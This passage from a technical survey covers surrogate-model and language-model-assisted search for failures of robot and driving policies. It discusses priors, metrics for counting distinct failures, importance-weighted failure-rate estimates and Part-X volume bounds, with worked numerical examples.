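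Whether low-fidelity screening is worthwhile despite false alarms depends on the base failure rate. If finding a candidate takes c units of low-fidelity runs, checking it takes one 20-unit high-fidelity run, and a share r of candidates prove real, then each confirmed failure takes (20 + c)/r units. This is 133 units when c = 20 and r = 30%. Random high-fidelity runs take 400 units per failure when the base failure rate is 5%, but only 56 when it is 35.6%, the rate Kanwal and colleagues measured for GR00T-N1.6.

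Confirming a failure takes more reruns when the policy behaves differently on each rollout. Under the earlier rule, which requires three failures in ten reruns, confirming a scenario that fails 60% of the time uses about 100 units, and rejecting a false alarm that fails 5% of the time uses about 168. A tester with a detailed simulator can save real trials by rejecting most false alarms there first. The robot then runs only the remaining scenarios and the random ones reserved for finding hidden failures.

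## Language models as a source of starting scenarios

The searches described so far start from random scenarios because a surrogate has no training data until the first rollouts finish. Before anyone runs the policy, a large language model can suggest scenarios that may cause failures, because its training text includes crash reports, robotics papers and accounts of everyday accidents such as spilled drinks.

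### Four roles in a search

*Choosing the parameters.* The tester describes the task and asks the language model which of the 36 numbers in the tabletop scene to vary. A shorter list makes each rollout more informative, but the search can't find a failure that depends on an omitted parameter. The geometric red-teaming experiments tested a similar use of a vision-language model. The search found worse failures when the model chose the handles than when a geometric procedure did.

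A language model can propose the first scenarios, replacing some or all of the initial random scenes. A bad suggestion uses up one rollout, but the surrogate still learns from the result as it would from any other.

The tester can use a language model's description of where failures are likely to build a prior, a probability distribution π(x) over scenarios. To do this, the tester can ask the model to rate each region of the table, or ask it for many scenes and count how many fall in each region.

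A language model can generate new scenes after every rollout, using the results so far. The acquisition function can then select from these scenes and the usual random candidates.

### A prior that fades

The πBO method, which Ramezani and colleagues tried with a hand-written prior, combines a prior with any non-negative acquisition function α, such as expected improvement. For rollout number n, it chooses the scenario with the highest value of

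score(x) = α(x) × π(x)^(β/n)

The constant β sets how long the prior matters. If π is nine times as high in scene A as in scene B, and β is 10, the prior favours scene A by a factor of 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, at the first rollout. The factor falls to 9 at the tenth rollout and 1.25 at the hundredth.

A small example shows how a wrong prior can slow the search. A tester divides the table into ten areas. The arm always fails when the cup stands in one particular area and never fails elsewhere, but this isn't built into the surrogate. The surrogate treats each area's failure rate as unknown, with all values equally likely, and results in one area don't change its predictions for the others. After k passes in an area, it predicts a failure chance of 1/(k + 2) for the next rollout there, and the search uses this chance as α. Without a prior, the search tries the areas in random order and finds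 the failure after 5.5 rollouts on average.

Now a language model names the area beside the glass. The tester gives that area a prior of 50% and each of the others 5.6%. If the model is right, the first rollout fails. If it is wrong and β is 10, the search proceeds as follows:

1. It spends the first ten rollouts beside the glass, and all of them pass.
2. At rollout 11, the predicted failure chance there is 1/12, but the prior still multiplies it by 7.4 relative to the other areas. The result, 0.61, beats the 0.5 of an untested area, so the search stays.
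3. At rollout 12, the same calculation gives 6.2/13 = 0.48, and the search finally moves on.
4. It tries each of the other nine areas once and finds the failure at rollout 16 on average.

The table compares this with a smaller β and with a search that uses the suggestion only as its first scenario. The last column shows how often the suggestion must be right to save rollouts on average.

| Use of the suggestion | Rollouts if right | Average rollouts if wrong | Must be right more often than |
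|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 on average | 5.5 | – |
| Prior, β = 10 | 1 | 16 | 70% |
| Prior, β = 2 | 1 | 9 | 44% |
| First scenario only | 1 | 6 | 10% |

The misleading prior adds 10.5 rollouts to the search with β = 10 and 3.5 with β = 2, while a misleading first scenario adds only half a rollout. Even a well-calibrated prior can slow the search. If the suggestion is right half the time, as the prior's 50% implies, the search with β = 10 takes 8.5 rollouts on average, three more than with no prior.

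The first scenario does so well here because one rollout is enough to tell whether an area fails. If the arm failed in only 20% of rollouts in the bad area, a single test there would miss the weakness four times out of five, and a prior that kept the search there longer would be more useful.

The effect of a prior of exactly zero never fades, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The tester can avoid this by mixing the language model's distribution with a uniform one, for example 80% language model and 20% uniform.

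### A language model inside the loop

LLAMBO, from *Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* (2024), gives a language model three jobs in the optimization loop:

1. From a written description of the problem, the model proposes the starting points.
2. It acts as the surrogate. The prompt lists past points with their results, and the model predicts the result at a new point. Repeating the question several times gives a mean and a spread.
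3. It proposes candidates. The prompt asks for points that would achieve a target slightly better than the best result so far, and expected improvement picks one of them.

The target is the lowest result minus a fraction of the range of results. In a failure search with margins from 0.2 to 5.0 cm and a fraction of 0.1, the target would be 0.2 − 0.1 × (5.0 − 0.2) = −0.28 cm, so the prompt would specify a scene that fails by about 3 mm.

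LLAMBO was tested on tuning the settings of machine-learning models, where it helped most when few results were available, but not on finding robot failures. The difference matters because much has been published about which learning rates and tree depths work well, but nothing about the weaknesses of a newly trained policy. A language model also takes much longer than a Gaussian process to make predictions, so using one to score 10,000 candidate scenes would be slow.

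### Language models in driving tests

Most of the experiments are in simulated driving and use language models without a surrogate for the safety margin. In *A Survey on the Application of Large Language Models in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) find that the models are mainly used to generate scenarios. One method in the survey comes close to having the language model choose parameters. The model extracts scenarios with parameter ranges from accident reports, and a search algorithm then picks the values.

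In *ChatScene*, Zhang, Xu and Li (2024) had GPT-4 write descriptions of traffic situations, such as a car ahead braking suddenly. Their system splits each description into the other road user's behaviour, the road layout and the starting positions. It retrieves matching simulator code for each part from a library, because code that language models wrote directly often failed to run. The code leaves some values open, such as the other car's speed. The system runs 50 simulations for each combination of description and route. After every ten, it narrows the range of each value to within one standard deviation of the mean of the values that led to collisions. If those values follow a normal distribution, as the method assumes, the new range excludes about a third of the values that led to collisions.

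The selected scenes caused collisions in 83.1% of tests on three learned drivers, compared with 67.6% for the best of four other generators. But Zhang and colleagues kept only the two worst scenes out of every 50, so that figure isn't the share of simulations that found a failure. The search took 20,000 simulations to cover five descriptions, ten routes and eight types of traffic situation. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the narrowing ranges. The paper's "surrogate" is a stand-in driver used to select scenes, not a model that predicts margins.

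A language model can also choose which vehicle should cause the crash. In *LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a short program that ranks the vehicles in a recorded traffic scene. A traffic-forecasting network then generates possible paths for the top-ranked vehicle, and the simulator runs the one most likely to make it hit the car under test. After each round of simulations, the language model revises the program based on the collision rate. The network predicts traffic rather than safety margins, so this search has no surrogate in the sense used here either.

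The table shows the collision rates for a learned driver. Both hand-written rules rank vehicles by the danger they pose, one using the time left before a collision and the other using a measure based on the vehicles' motion.

| Vehicle chosen by | One attacker | Two attackers | Five attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.1% | 26.9% | 36.9% |
| Shortest time to collision | 37.9% | 45.4% | 54.0% |
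| Motion-based rule | 37.5% | 44.6% | 54.8% |
| Language model's program | 45.0% | 50.8% | 54.8% |

With one attacker, the simplest rule provides more than two-thirds of the gain over random choice. With five attackers, the language model has no advantage over the motion-based rule. Producing the program took 4.4 hours on average, including 2.3 hours of simulation. The rules were not tuned, and using the same 2.3 hours of simulation to adjust their weights might have narrowed the gap.

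In *Seeking to Collide*, the same group later used the language model during the rollout (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025). The model infers the most dangerous manoeuvre for a nearby vehicle from the traffic so far, then writes code for the vehicle's path. The paper reports a 75% collision rate and a drop in the average shortest time to collision from 1.62 to 1.08 seconds. The method stores code that worked and reuses it in similar situations, but it does not fit a surrogate.

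Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model Driven Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, generated both the roads and the traffic, again without a surrogate. The driver under test, itself a language model, completed 50% of the generated scenes with a fork in the road and 80% of scenes in which the same number of vehicles made random trips. The reported spreads are consistent with ten scenes of each kind, which would mean five failures against two. If the two kinds of scene were equally hard, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time.

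*Risk-Aware Driving Scenario Analysis with Large Language Models* (Gao, Piccinini and Betz, 2025), an early version of *From Words to Collisions*, mainly uses language models to judge finished scenarios. Gao and colleagues took 100 simulated collisions and asked the models which obstacle the car had hit. Accuracy was below 25% when the prompt gave positions on a fixed grid, around 75% when it gave them relative to the car, and above 90% when it included the distance and time to collision for each obstacle, though that last prompt already contained most of the answer. The study doesn't use a surrogate or compare search methods, and it turned only one safe scene into a collision, after several prompts. The results suggest that a tester who wants useful proposals should describe the cup's position relative to the glass instead of listing raw coordinates.

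### Robot studies and fair comparisons

No robot manipulation or navigation study from 2025 or 2026 appears to combine language-model proposals with a surrogate fitted to rollouts. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, October 2026), a navigation study, comes closest. It tests a simulated robot that must visit numbered tiles in order without hitting obstacles. One language model proposes layouts, another criticizes them, and the simulator runs each revised layout 50 times. If the robot succeeds in 45 runs or fewer, crashes more than 24 times or visits less than three-quarters of the tiles, the framework next prompts for similar layouts. Otherwise it prompts for something different.

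This fixed rule replaces an acquisition function, and it is easy to satisfy. The robot completed about 80% of runs in random layouts, so even an average random layout would count as a discovery worth repeating. Hodge and colleagues gave the language models and two random generators the same budget of 512 layouts with 50 runs each. The robot succeeded less often in the language models' layouts than in the random ones. Its rewards were generally higher in the language models' layouts, but more of them produced extremely low rewards. The benefit therefore seems to come from a minority of very hard layouts.

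To show that a language model helps, a study has to hold the number of rollouts fixed and compare the model with both random starts and priors written by people. The table applies these conditions to the five studies that describe their comparisons in enough detail. None of the five studies fitted a surrogate to the safety margin.

| Study | Language model's task | Random baseline | Human-written baseline | Equal number of rollouts |
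|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | describes traffic situations | no | yes, rule-based generators | not shown |
| Mei and colleagues, *LLM-attacker* | ranks vehicles | yes | yes | no, extra tuning runs |
| Lu and colleagues | designs roads and traffic | yes | no | unclear |
| Gao and colleagues | judges collisions | no | no | no search compared |
| Hodge and colleagues | proposes obstacle layouts | yes | no | yes |

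No study meets all the conditions. The human-written baseline matters because simple rules can work well. For example, a prior towards extreme values helped Bayesian optimization on the control benchmarks. A language model that suggests heavy cups and dim light may add nothing to such a rule.

A proper test would compare versions of one surrogate search that differ only in how they start: with random scenes, evenly spread scenes, scenes or a prior from an engineer, or scenes or a prior from a language model. Each version would have a budget of 100 rollouts, including any used to tune the prompts, and would be repeated enough times to average out chance differences.

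### Familiar failures, invalid scenes and repeats

Language models tend to suggest failures that people have already described. The eight traffic situations in Zhang and colleagues' tests come from a driving competition that based them on official accident reports. A learned policy can fail for reasons that don't appear in such reports, though human drivers' crashes are a reasonable guide to what makes driving hard. For example, a language model would have no basis for suggesting the 4 cm shift that made the policy fail in *WorldFailBench*, though it might well suggest a slippery cup.

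Zhao and colleagues cite a study of emergency braking in which language models helped identify 20% more hazardous scenarios than manual methods. A longer list of hazardous scenarios is useful when choosing parameters, but the policy may not fail in any of them. To find unfamiliar failures, the tester has to reserve some rollouts for scenes the language model didn't help choose.

Invalid scenes are common, but catching them often takes little computation. In Lu and colleagues' tests, 20% to 30% of single attempts produced files that the simulator couldn't use. When the language model had to write the complete road file without a conversion tool, every attempt failed. Hodge and colleagues requested only four layouts at a time because larger batches contained formatting errors, and they checked every file before running it. If a quarter of proposals are invalid, getting 40 valid starting scenes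 takes about 53 proposals but no extra rollouts.

Scenes that load correctly but break the rules of the test are harder to catch. When Hodge and colleagues left the description of the robot out of the prompt, the model placed obstacles on the robot's starting point. A failure in such a scene isn't evidence of a flaw in the policy. Zhang and colleagues prevent many errors by retrieving code from a checked library, but Lu and colleagues object that this limits the search to situations the library covers.

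Language models also tend to produce repetitive scenarios. Lu and colleagues' system kept producing nearly the same road network, with four junction points and six road segments, when it lacked a separate step that first wrote a detailed description. Hodge and colleagues saw small models keep reusing a few themes, and two of their three worst layouts share a description of obstacles clustered near the start. Their prompts include short descriptions of recent layouts to discourage this, but the full history does not fit in the models' limited memory.

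Repeated proposals are especially harmful at the start of a surrogate search. Ten starting scenes with the cup beside the glass give a Gaussian process little more information than one would, and leave it uncertain about the rest of the table. Repeats also distort a prior built by counting proposals. If 12 of 20 proposals put the cup beside the glass, this may reflect the language model's bias rather than a 60% chance that the robot's weakness is there. The tester can measure each proposal's distance from the scenes already chosen, discard near-duplicates before running any simulations, and fill the gaps with random scenes.

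## Counting distinct failures and estimating those not found

Suppose two searches each run 200 rollouts to test an arm that picks up five kinds of object. Search A finds 40 failures, but all are the same missed grasp, in which the gripper closes too early on the cup. Search B finds 12 failures of six kinds, including that missed grasp. The table gives invented scores for both searches under the usual counting rules.

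| Counting rule | Search A | Search B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 40 | 12 | A |
| Failures absent from earlier records | 9 | 11 | B |
| Failures at least a set distance apart | 22 | 10 | A |
| Groups of similar trajectories, 6 groups in total | 1 | 6 | B |
| Groups of similar trajectories, 40 groups in total | 30 | 11 | A |
| Table squares with a failure (of 25) | 14 | 9 | A |
| Objects with a failure (of 5) | 1 | 4 | B |

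Search B gives a developer six problems to repair and search A gives one, but search A leads under four of the seven counts.

### What each rule counts

The *raw count* is the number of rollouts that failed. It measures how reliably a search returns to weak spots, and repeats inflate it.

Counting only failures absent from earlier records removes some repeats. Xu and colleagues round each scenario's parameters to four decimal places and call a failure novel if its scenario then differs from every failing scenario in the training log. This rule excludes exact replays, but if positions are in metres, moving a car's starting point by a millimetre makes an old failure count as novel.

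A *minimum-distance* rule is stricter. The tester goes through the failures and keeps each one only if it is at least a distance r from every failure already kept. The count depends on r and on the scale of each parameter. In the tests by Kanwal and colleagues, objects stand in a rectangle of 0.45 by 0.40 simulator units, so no two positions are more than 0.60 apart. If a tester numbered the seven objects from 1 to 7, swapping one object for another would add more distance than any change of position. Parameters irrelevant to the failure also add distance. Search A scores 22 because its scenes differ in lighting and camera angle, which have nothing to do with the missed grasp.

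*Trajectory clusters* group failures by what the robot did instead of how the scene looked. Xu and colleagues record one time series per failure: the car's position for parking, the torso's height for the humanoid and the distance from the road's centre for driving. They pad the shorter series with zeros, then use k-means, which sorts points into k groups around k centres. A search's score is the number of groups that contain at least one of its failures.

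The padding can separate failures that belong together. Suppose two cars follow the same path into the same parked car, but one recording lasts 30 steps and the other 40. If the crash happens 20 m from the coordinate origin, the ten extra steps add a distance of 20 × √10, or 63 m. By comparison, two paths that run 1 m apart for all 30 steps differ by 5.5 m.

Kanwal and colleagues use *trajectory coverage under failure*, which divides the space of positions into bins and measures the share that failing runs reach. This share rises with the number of failures even if their variety stays the same. If each failure lands in one of 100 bins at random, 70 failures cover about 50% of the bins and 130 cover about 73%. A fairer comparison between two such sets would draw 70 of the 130 failures at random and count the bins they reach.

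*Failed-object coverage* is the share of objects with at least one failure. It is easy to interpret, but it soon reaches its maximum. With 200 scenes and seven objects, each object appears about 29 times. If each appearance has a 35% chance of failure, the chance that a given object has no failures is about 4 in a million. Random sampling scored between 95.7% and 100% in Kanwal and colleagues' tests, so the measure could hardly distinguish between the methods.

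### Reporting a range of cluster numbers

The number of clusters k can change which search scores higher. The two invented searches have 52 failures between them. If k is 40, at most 12 clusters can contain a failure from search B, so at least 28 must contain only search A's missed grasps. The algorithm has to separate those grasps by some small difference, such as arm speed. If k is 2, search B can score at most 2, even though it found six kinds of failure.

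Biagiola and Tonella chose k, the number of clusters, with the silhouette coefficient, which compares how close each failure is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. This gives a single k, and a different k might reverse the ranking of methods. Xu and colleagues therefore report results for every k from 2 to 40, using the same clusters for all methods. Leading across that whole range is much stronger evidence that a method finds varied failures than leading at a single k.

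### Similar scenes with different causes

A robot can fail for different reasons in two almost identical scenes. For example, a finger may come down on the rim of a cup, but if the cup is 1 cm further left, the finger clears the rim and the arm brushes the glass. A minimum-distance rule with r = 2 cm would drop one of these failures, although a developer would have to fix both.

Failures with different causes can also share a trajectory. A cup that slips because its surface is wet may follow the same path to the table as one that slips because the policy squeezes too gently. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and behavioural clusters are only stand-ins for distinct faults and root causes.

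A tester can separate causes by changing one factor at a time and rerunning the failure. If drying the cup prevents one slip but not the other, the two slips have different causes. Each test takes at least one rollout, or several if the policy behaves randomly, so testing one or two failures from each cluster is more practical than testing all 40.

### Searches that reward variety

The simplest way to get variety from a surrogate search is a *penalty near known failures*. The tester multiplies the predicted chance of failure by a factor for each known failure at distance d:

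1 − exp(−d² / (2r²))

Suppose r is 5 cm. A scene 1 cm from a known failure has a 95% predicted chance of failure, but its factor is 0.02, so its score is about 0.02. A scene 15 cm away has a 30% chance and a factor close to 1, so its score is about 0.30, and the search runs the second scene.

Kanwal and colleagues add the two considerations instead of multiplying them. For rollout i of N, the score is

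score = α × (predicted chance of failure) + (1 − α) × (scaled distance), with α = min(0.85, i/N)

The distance is measured from the candidate to the nearest scene already tested, whether it passed or failed, and scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose candidate C has a failure chance of 0.9 and a distance of 0.1, while D has 0.3 and 0.9. With N = 200, D scores 0.84 at rollout 20 and C scores 0.18. C's score passes D's at rollout 115, and by rollout 170 C scores 0.78 and D scores 0.39. The weight on failure chance is capped at 0.85, so distance always keeps some weight.

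Their other algorithm sorts the candidates from most to least distant and runs the first one that the model predicts will fail. On GR00T-N1.6, over ten repetitions of 200 scenes, trajectory coverage under failure was 78.2% with random sampling, 79.9% with selection by distance alone, and 83.0% with this algorithm using a random forest. Part of the last increase may come from the algorithm finding more failures.

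*Quality-diversity search* defines variety by behaviour. It keeps an archive divided into cells, with one scenario in each. For the cup task, the cells could form a 10 × 10 grid, with the arm's smallest gap to the glass on one axis and the greatest height of the cup on the other. The search then works as follows:

1. Run some random scenarios and place each in the cell that matches the robot's behaviour.
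2. If two scenarios belong in the same cell, keep the one with the lower safety margin.
3. Pick a filled cell at random, make a small change to its scenario and run the result.
4. Put the new scenario in its cell if the cell is empty or the new margin is lower. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

In a grid that sorts failures by gap and height, forty missed grasps with the same gap and height would fall in one cell, however different the scenes looked. The study that evolved difficult terrains for legged robots used this kind of method.

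The tester's choice of axes determines which differences between failures count. If two faults produce the same gap and height, they fall in the same cell, and the archive keeps only one of them. Adding axes prevents this, but five axes with ten divisions each give 100,000 cells. With a random policy, a scenario can also stay in the archive because of one unlucky rollout, so the tester should rerun the archived failures with fresh seeds.

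Filling even 100 cells takes at least 100 rollouts, and usually many more, because most changes to a scenario lead back to a filled cell. A *surrogate-assisted* version fits models that predict both the margin and the behaviour. It fills the archive with thousands of predicted results, runs the most promising scenario from each of several cells, and then refits the models. If the behaviour model is wrong, a scenario lands in a different cell from the one predicted, and the search may fill fewer cells than expected. Bartlett and colleagues use a related method without cells.

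### Why a search's failures can't be averaged

The Good–Turing estimate uses the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once to approximate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If random sampling finds 12 failures and three kinds appear exactly once, that chance is roughly 3/12, or 25%. The estimate doesn't work for failures from an adaptive search, because the search determines which kinds turn up.

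The same problem affects the failure rate. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* tested a neural network that locates the runway in an aircraft's camera images. The network missed the runway in 571 (57.2%) of the 999 approaches chosen by the paper's search, which deliberately concentrated on approaches where the network fails. The estimated failure probability in normal operation was 0.58%, about a hundredth of the rate in the search.

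*Importance weights* correct for this. Let p(x) be the probability of a scenario in normal operation and q(x) the probability with which the search chose it. If fᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimate from n rollouts is

p̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] fᵢ

Suppose the cup stands beside the glass in 2% of normal scenes, but the search puts it there in half of its 100 rollouts.

1. Beside the glass, 30 of 50 rollouts fail. Elsewhere, 1 of 50 fails. The raw average is 31%.
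2. A rollout beside the glass has the weight 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and one elsewhere has the weight 0.98/0.5 = 1.96.
3. The estimate is (30 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96) / 100, or 3.2%.

The single failure elsewhere contributes more to the estimate than the other 30 together. Without it, the estimate would be 1.2%. The paper's variance formula gives a 99% interval of 3.2 ± 5.1 percentage points, so the failure rate remains very uncertain even though the search found 31 failures. More rollouts in ordinary scenes would narrow the interval.

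The weights are valid only if q is known and is above zero wherever a failure is possible. An ordinary Bayesian optimization loop doesn't meet this condition, because it always runs the scenario with the best acquisition score, which makes q zero for every other scenario. To use weights, the tester can draw scenarios at random with probabilities that rise with the score, and record the probability of each draw.

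### Estimating the failure probability from a surrogate

For systems that give the same result every time, Bayesian safety validation avoids the weights of individual rollouts by averaging over the surrogate. It needs only pass/fail results. A Gaussian process with a fixed length scale models the log-odds of failure, and a conversion gives a predicted failure chance f̂(x) with an uncertainty s(x). In every round t, three rules each choose one scenario:

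- *Exploration* maximizes s(x) p(x)^(1/(αt)), where α is a constant. It favours uncertain scenarios that are likely in normal operation.
- *Boundary refinement* maximizes [f̂(x)(1 − f̂(x)) + 0.1 s(x)] p(x)^(1/(αt)). The product f̂(1 − f̂) is largest where the predicted chance is 50%.
- *Failure sampling* draws a scenario from p(x), restricted to the region where f̂(x) + 0.1 s(x) is at least 0.5.

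The exponent reduces the influence of p over successive rounds. With α = 1, a scenario that is 100 times less likely than another has a 100-fold disadvantage in the first round but only a 1.6-fold disadvantage in the tenth, so the search eventually covers improbable scenarios too.

The final estimate goes through a fine grid of scenarios, 500 × 500 for two parameters, and adds up the probability of those where the surrogate predicts failure:

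p̂ = Σᵢ p(xᵢ) ĝ(xᵢ) / Σᵢ p(xᵢ)

Here ĝ is 1 if the predicted chance is at least 50% and 0 otherwise. If the tester later gets better data on normal operation, they can recompute the sum with the new p without running more rollouts, although the surrogate may be inaccurate in areas that mattered little under the old p.

On three artificial two-parameter problems with known failure probabilities, the method's estimates after 999 evaluations were off by 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1% of the true value. The same Gaussian process fitted to uniformly random scenarios was off by 26%, 17% and 5%. On the third problem, a regular grid did almost as well as the method, with an error of 0.3%.

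The rules behave differently in a further test with only 90 evaluations. The test problem has two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other.

| Rules used | Evaluations that failed | Error in the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 94% |
| Failure sampling only | 71% | 22% |
| All three | 30% | 4% |

Failure sampling found the most failures, but the error in its estimate of the failure probability was about six times that of the full method. Boundary refinement did worst because it tends to keep working on the first failure region it finds. A tester who wants an accurate estimate has to accept finding fewer failures.

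On the runway detector, the estimate settled after just over 400 evaluations. Random sampling would have produced about 6 failures in 999 approaches, and its estimate would have had a standard error of 0.24 percentage points, which is large relative to the estimated failure rate of 0.58%. The surrogate's estimate is steadier, but nobody knows the true value. The test varied only the glide angle and the distance to the runway, and according to the paper, the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution of these two variables.

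The 50% threshold would be misleading for a policy with random behaviour. If an arm fails in 10% of rollouts in every scene, an accurate surrogate predicts 10% everywhere, so ĝ is always zero and so is the estimated failure probability. For such systems, the method instead averages the actual outcomes with importance weights, dividing by the sum of the weights. On a simulated navigation task with a failure probability of about 0.041%, roughly 9% of the runs the method chose failed, and its estimate varied less than the one from random sampling.

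### Bounding the failing volume with Part-X

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, estimate how much of the scenario space fails. Their method divides the space into boxes and fits a separate Gaussian process to each:

1. Treat the whole space as one box.
2. In each undecided box, run enough scenarios to fit the model, then add some that expected improvement chooses.
3. Compute an optimistic margin μ + z s and a pessimistic margin μ − z s at many points in the box, where z sets the confidence level.
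4. If even the optimistic margins are all negative, label the box failing. If even the pessimistic ones are all positive, label it safe. Otherwise, cut it in two along a randomly chosen parameter.
5. Keep running a few scenarios in labelled boxes, mostly where the model gives failure the highest average probability, and withdraw a label if the new results contradict it.
6. Stop when the budget runs out or no undecided box is large enough to cut.

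Suppose the method labels half the table safe and a quarter failing, and leaves a quarter undecided. If the labels are right, the failing volume is between 25% and 50% of the space. A narrower estimate is the total volume where the Gaussian processes predict a negative margin, including in undecided boxes. The failing fraction of the space equals the failure probability only if every scenario is equally likely.

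On a standard test function with a failing volume of 7.6%, the failing and undecided boxes together made up 29% of the space after 5,000 evaluations, while the Gaussian processes estimated 7.6%. On another function, with a true failing volume of 17.0%, the estimates were 32% and 17.7%. The Gaussian process estimates are much closer to the true values than the conservative box totals, but they depend entirely on the models.

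The error guarantee has demanding assumptions. The margin must be bounded and smooth within pieces of the space, which allows cliffs between them. The kernel settings must be known in advance, although in practice the method estimates them from the data. For a box with n rollouts, the error rate then stays below

[ln(1/P) + ln(1/a) + 2 ln n + 1] / n

with probability at least 1 − a, where P is a probability that the Gaussian process supplies for the box. With P = 0.5 and a = 0.05, the limit is 14% for 100 rollouts and 1.9% for 1,000. The guarantee for the whole space multiplies the terms for the boxes as if they were independent. For ten boxes with 100 rollouts each, the result is only 0.86¹⁰, or 22%. At the budgets typical of robot testing, the formal guarantee is therefore too weak to support a safety claim.

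Pedrielli and colleagues also tested a simulated F-16 autopilot that has to pull up before the aircraft hits the ground. Three angles describe the aircraft's starting attitude, and the difficulty depends on its starting altitude. They ran 50 searches of 5,000 simulations at each altitude. The margin is the aircraft's lowest height in feet.

| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X searches that found a failure | Random searches that found a failure | Estimated failing scenarios per million | Upper 95% limit | Lowest margin found by Part-X |
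|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 687 | 702 | −38.5 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 4.9 | 12.0 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 3.3 | 9.3 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 8.8 | +0.06 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.05 | +11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | +61.7 |

Part-X found very rare failures more often than random sampling did, but its volume estimates are less convincing for failures this rare. The lowest margin rises almost foot for foot with the altitude, which suggests that failures disappear between 2,338.4 and 2,338.5 ft, but the volume estimate barely changes over that range. At 2,338 ft, 15 of 50 random searches found a failure, which would be expected if about 71 scenarios per million failed. That rate is six times Part-X's upper limit, so the two results can't both be accurate.

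### When a search finds nothing

One unsuccessful search is weak evidence that a system has no failures. In the F-16 results, failures exist at 2,338.4 ft, but 46 of the 50 Part-X searches found none in 5,000 simulations. Pedrielli and colleagues call such a result inconclusive when the estimated volume is above zero but its interval includes zero. The engineer then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or continue testing.

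The earlier rule that 299 passes on randomly sampled scenarios put the base failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, doesn't apply to passes from an adaptive search. The search may have run most of its rollouts near a few scenarios with low but positive margins and never sampled a region where the robot fails. Any conclusion about untested scenarios therefore depends on the surrogate's assumptions, as it does with the stopping rule of Ghosh and colleagues.

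Importance weights don't solve the problem either. If every rollout passes, the weighted estimate and its calculated variance are both zero, so the confidence interval contains only zero, even though the tests haven't ruled out failures.

A tester can bound the base failure rate without relying on the surrogate by reserving part of the budget for random scenarios. If 60 of 200 rollouts are random and all 60 pass, the rate is below 4.9% with 95% confidence. The 140 adaptive rollouts don't lower this bound, but they are more likely to find a failure than random ones if the surrogate is reasonably accurate.

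The tester can also measure how often the search misses a known weakness. One way is to make the simulated gripper release the cup whenever the cup is in one small area of the table, then repeat the search with different random seeds. If all 20 repetitions find this planted failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the search finds it at least 86% of the time. At 200 rollouts per search, this takes 4,000 rollouts, so it is practical only in a fast simulator. The result applies only to failures of similar size and shape.

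## How many failures surrogate search finds compared with random sampling

Published results for surrogate search range from no gain over random sampling to almost 30 times as many failures found. Part of this spread comes from differences between the systems tested, and the rest from how each study counts rollouts and failures and how often the policy fails in random scenes.

### Rules for a fair comparison

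Surrogate search and random sampling can be compared fairly only if both get the same number of rollouts, drawn from the same range of scenarios. The search's total has to include the random rollouts that start it, so if a search runs 30 random scenarios and then chooses 70 more, random sampling should get 100 rollouts.

The surrogate's training data is harder to account for. A surrogate trained on the policy's own training log needs no extra simulations. But if the tester runs 2,000 simulations only to train the surrogate, random sampling should get another 2,000. When several searches can share one surrogate, it is best to report the result both with and without counting the training simulations.

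Search methods can take very different amounts of time to run the same number of rollouts. In the driving test by Xu and colleagues, a search with the hill climber took 30 to 40 hours for 50 rollouts because it kept producing invalid roads. At one minute each, at least 1,800 random rollouts would fit in that time. Nejati and colleagues note that running times depend on the computer and are hard to reproduce, while the number of simulations is easy to reproduce but doesn't reflect how long each method takes per simulation. Studies should therefore report both running time and the number of simulations.

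Each search also needs to be repeated with different random seeds. At a base failure rate of 1.4%, about half of random searches with 50 rollouts find nothing, so one run of each method provides little evidence about either. Nejati and colleagues consider the usual 10 to 30 repetitions rather few for statistical tests.

Finally, the failures have to be real. Confirming this involves checking that the robot is to blame and, if its policy has random behaviour, rerunning the failures with new seeds. In one of their earlier studies, Nejati and colleagues counted some scenes in which a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as failures, and they later changed the score to steer the search away from such scenes.

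### The largest possible gain

If the base failure rate is p, random sampling finds pN failures on average in N rollouts. No search can find more than N. The gain, meaning the ratio of the two counts, therefore can't exceed

N / (pN) = 1/p

GR00T-N1.6 fails in 35.6% of random scenes, so a search can find at most 2.8 times as many failures as random sampling does in the same number of rollouts. For the parking policy, which has a failure rate of 1.4%, the limit is 71 times. The same limits apply to how much faster a search can find its first failure, because random sampling needs 1/p rollouts on average, where p is the failure rate, and every method needs at least one.

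In practice, the maximum gain over random sampling is lower. If the first 30 of 100 rollouts are random, a perfect search of the parking policy finds about 70.4 failures and random sampling finds 1.4, so the search finds 50 times as many instead of 71. Randomness in the policy lowers the maximum further. If a policy fails in 5% of rollouts on average and in 60% of rollouts in its weakest scene, a search that ran only that scene would find 12 times as many failures as random sampling, instead of 20.

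A gain in the number of failures found is hard to judge without knowing the largest gain possible, which depends on the base failure rate. At a base rate of 50%, the maximum gain is 2, so a gain of 1.8 is close to perfect and means that 90% of the chosen rollouts fail. At a base rate of 1%, a tenfold gain still leaves 90% of the rollouts passing. This limit applies only to the raw count of failures. A search that finds six kinds of failure where random sampling finds one has a sixfold gain in kinds, whatever the base failure rate.

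### Vision-language-action models

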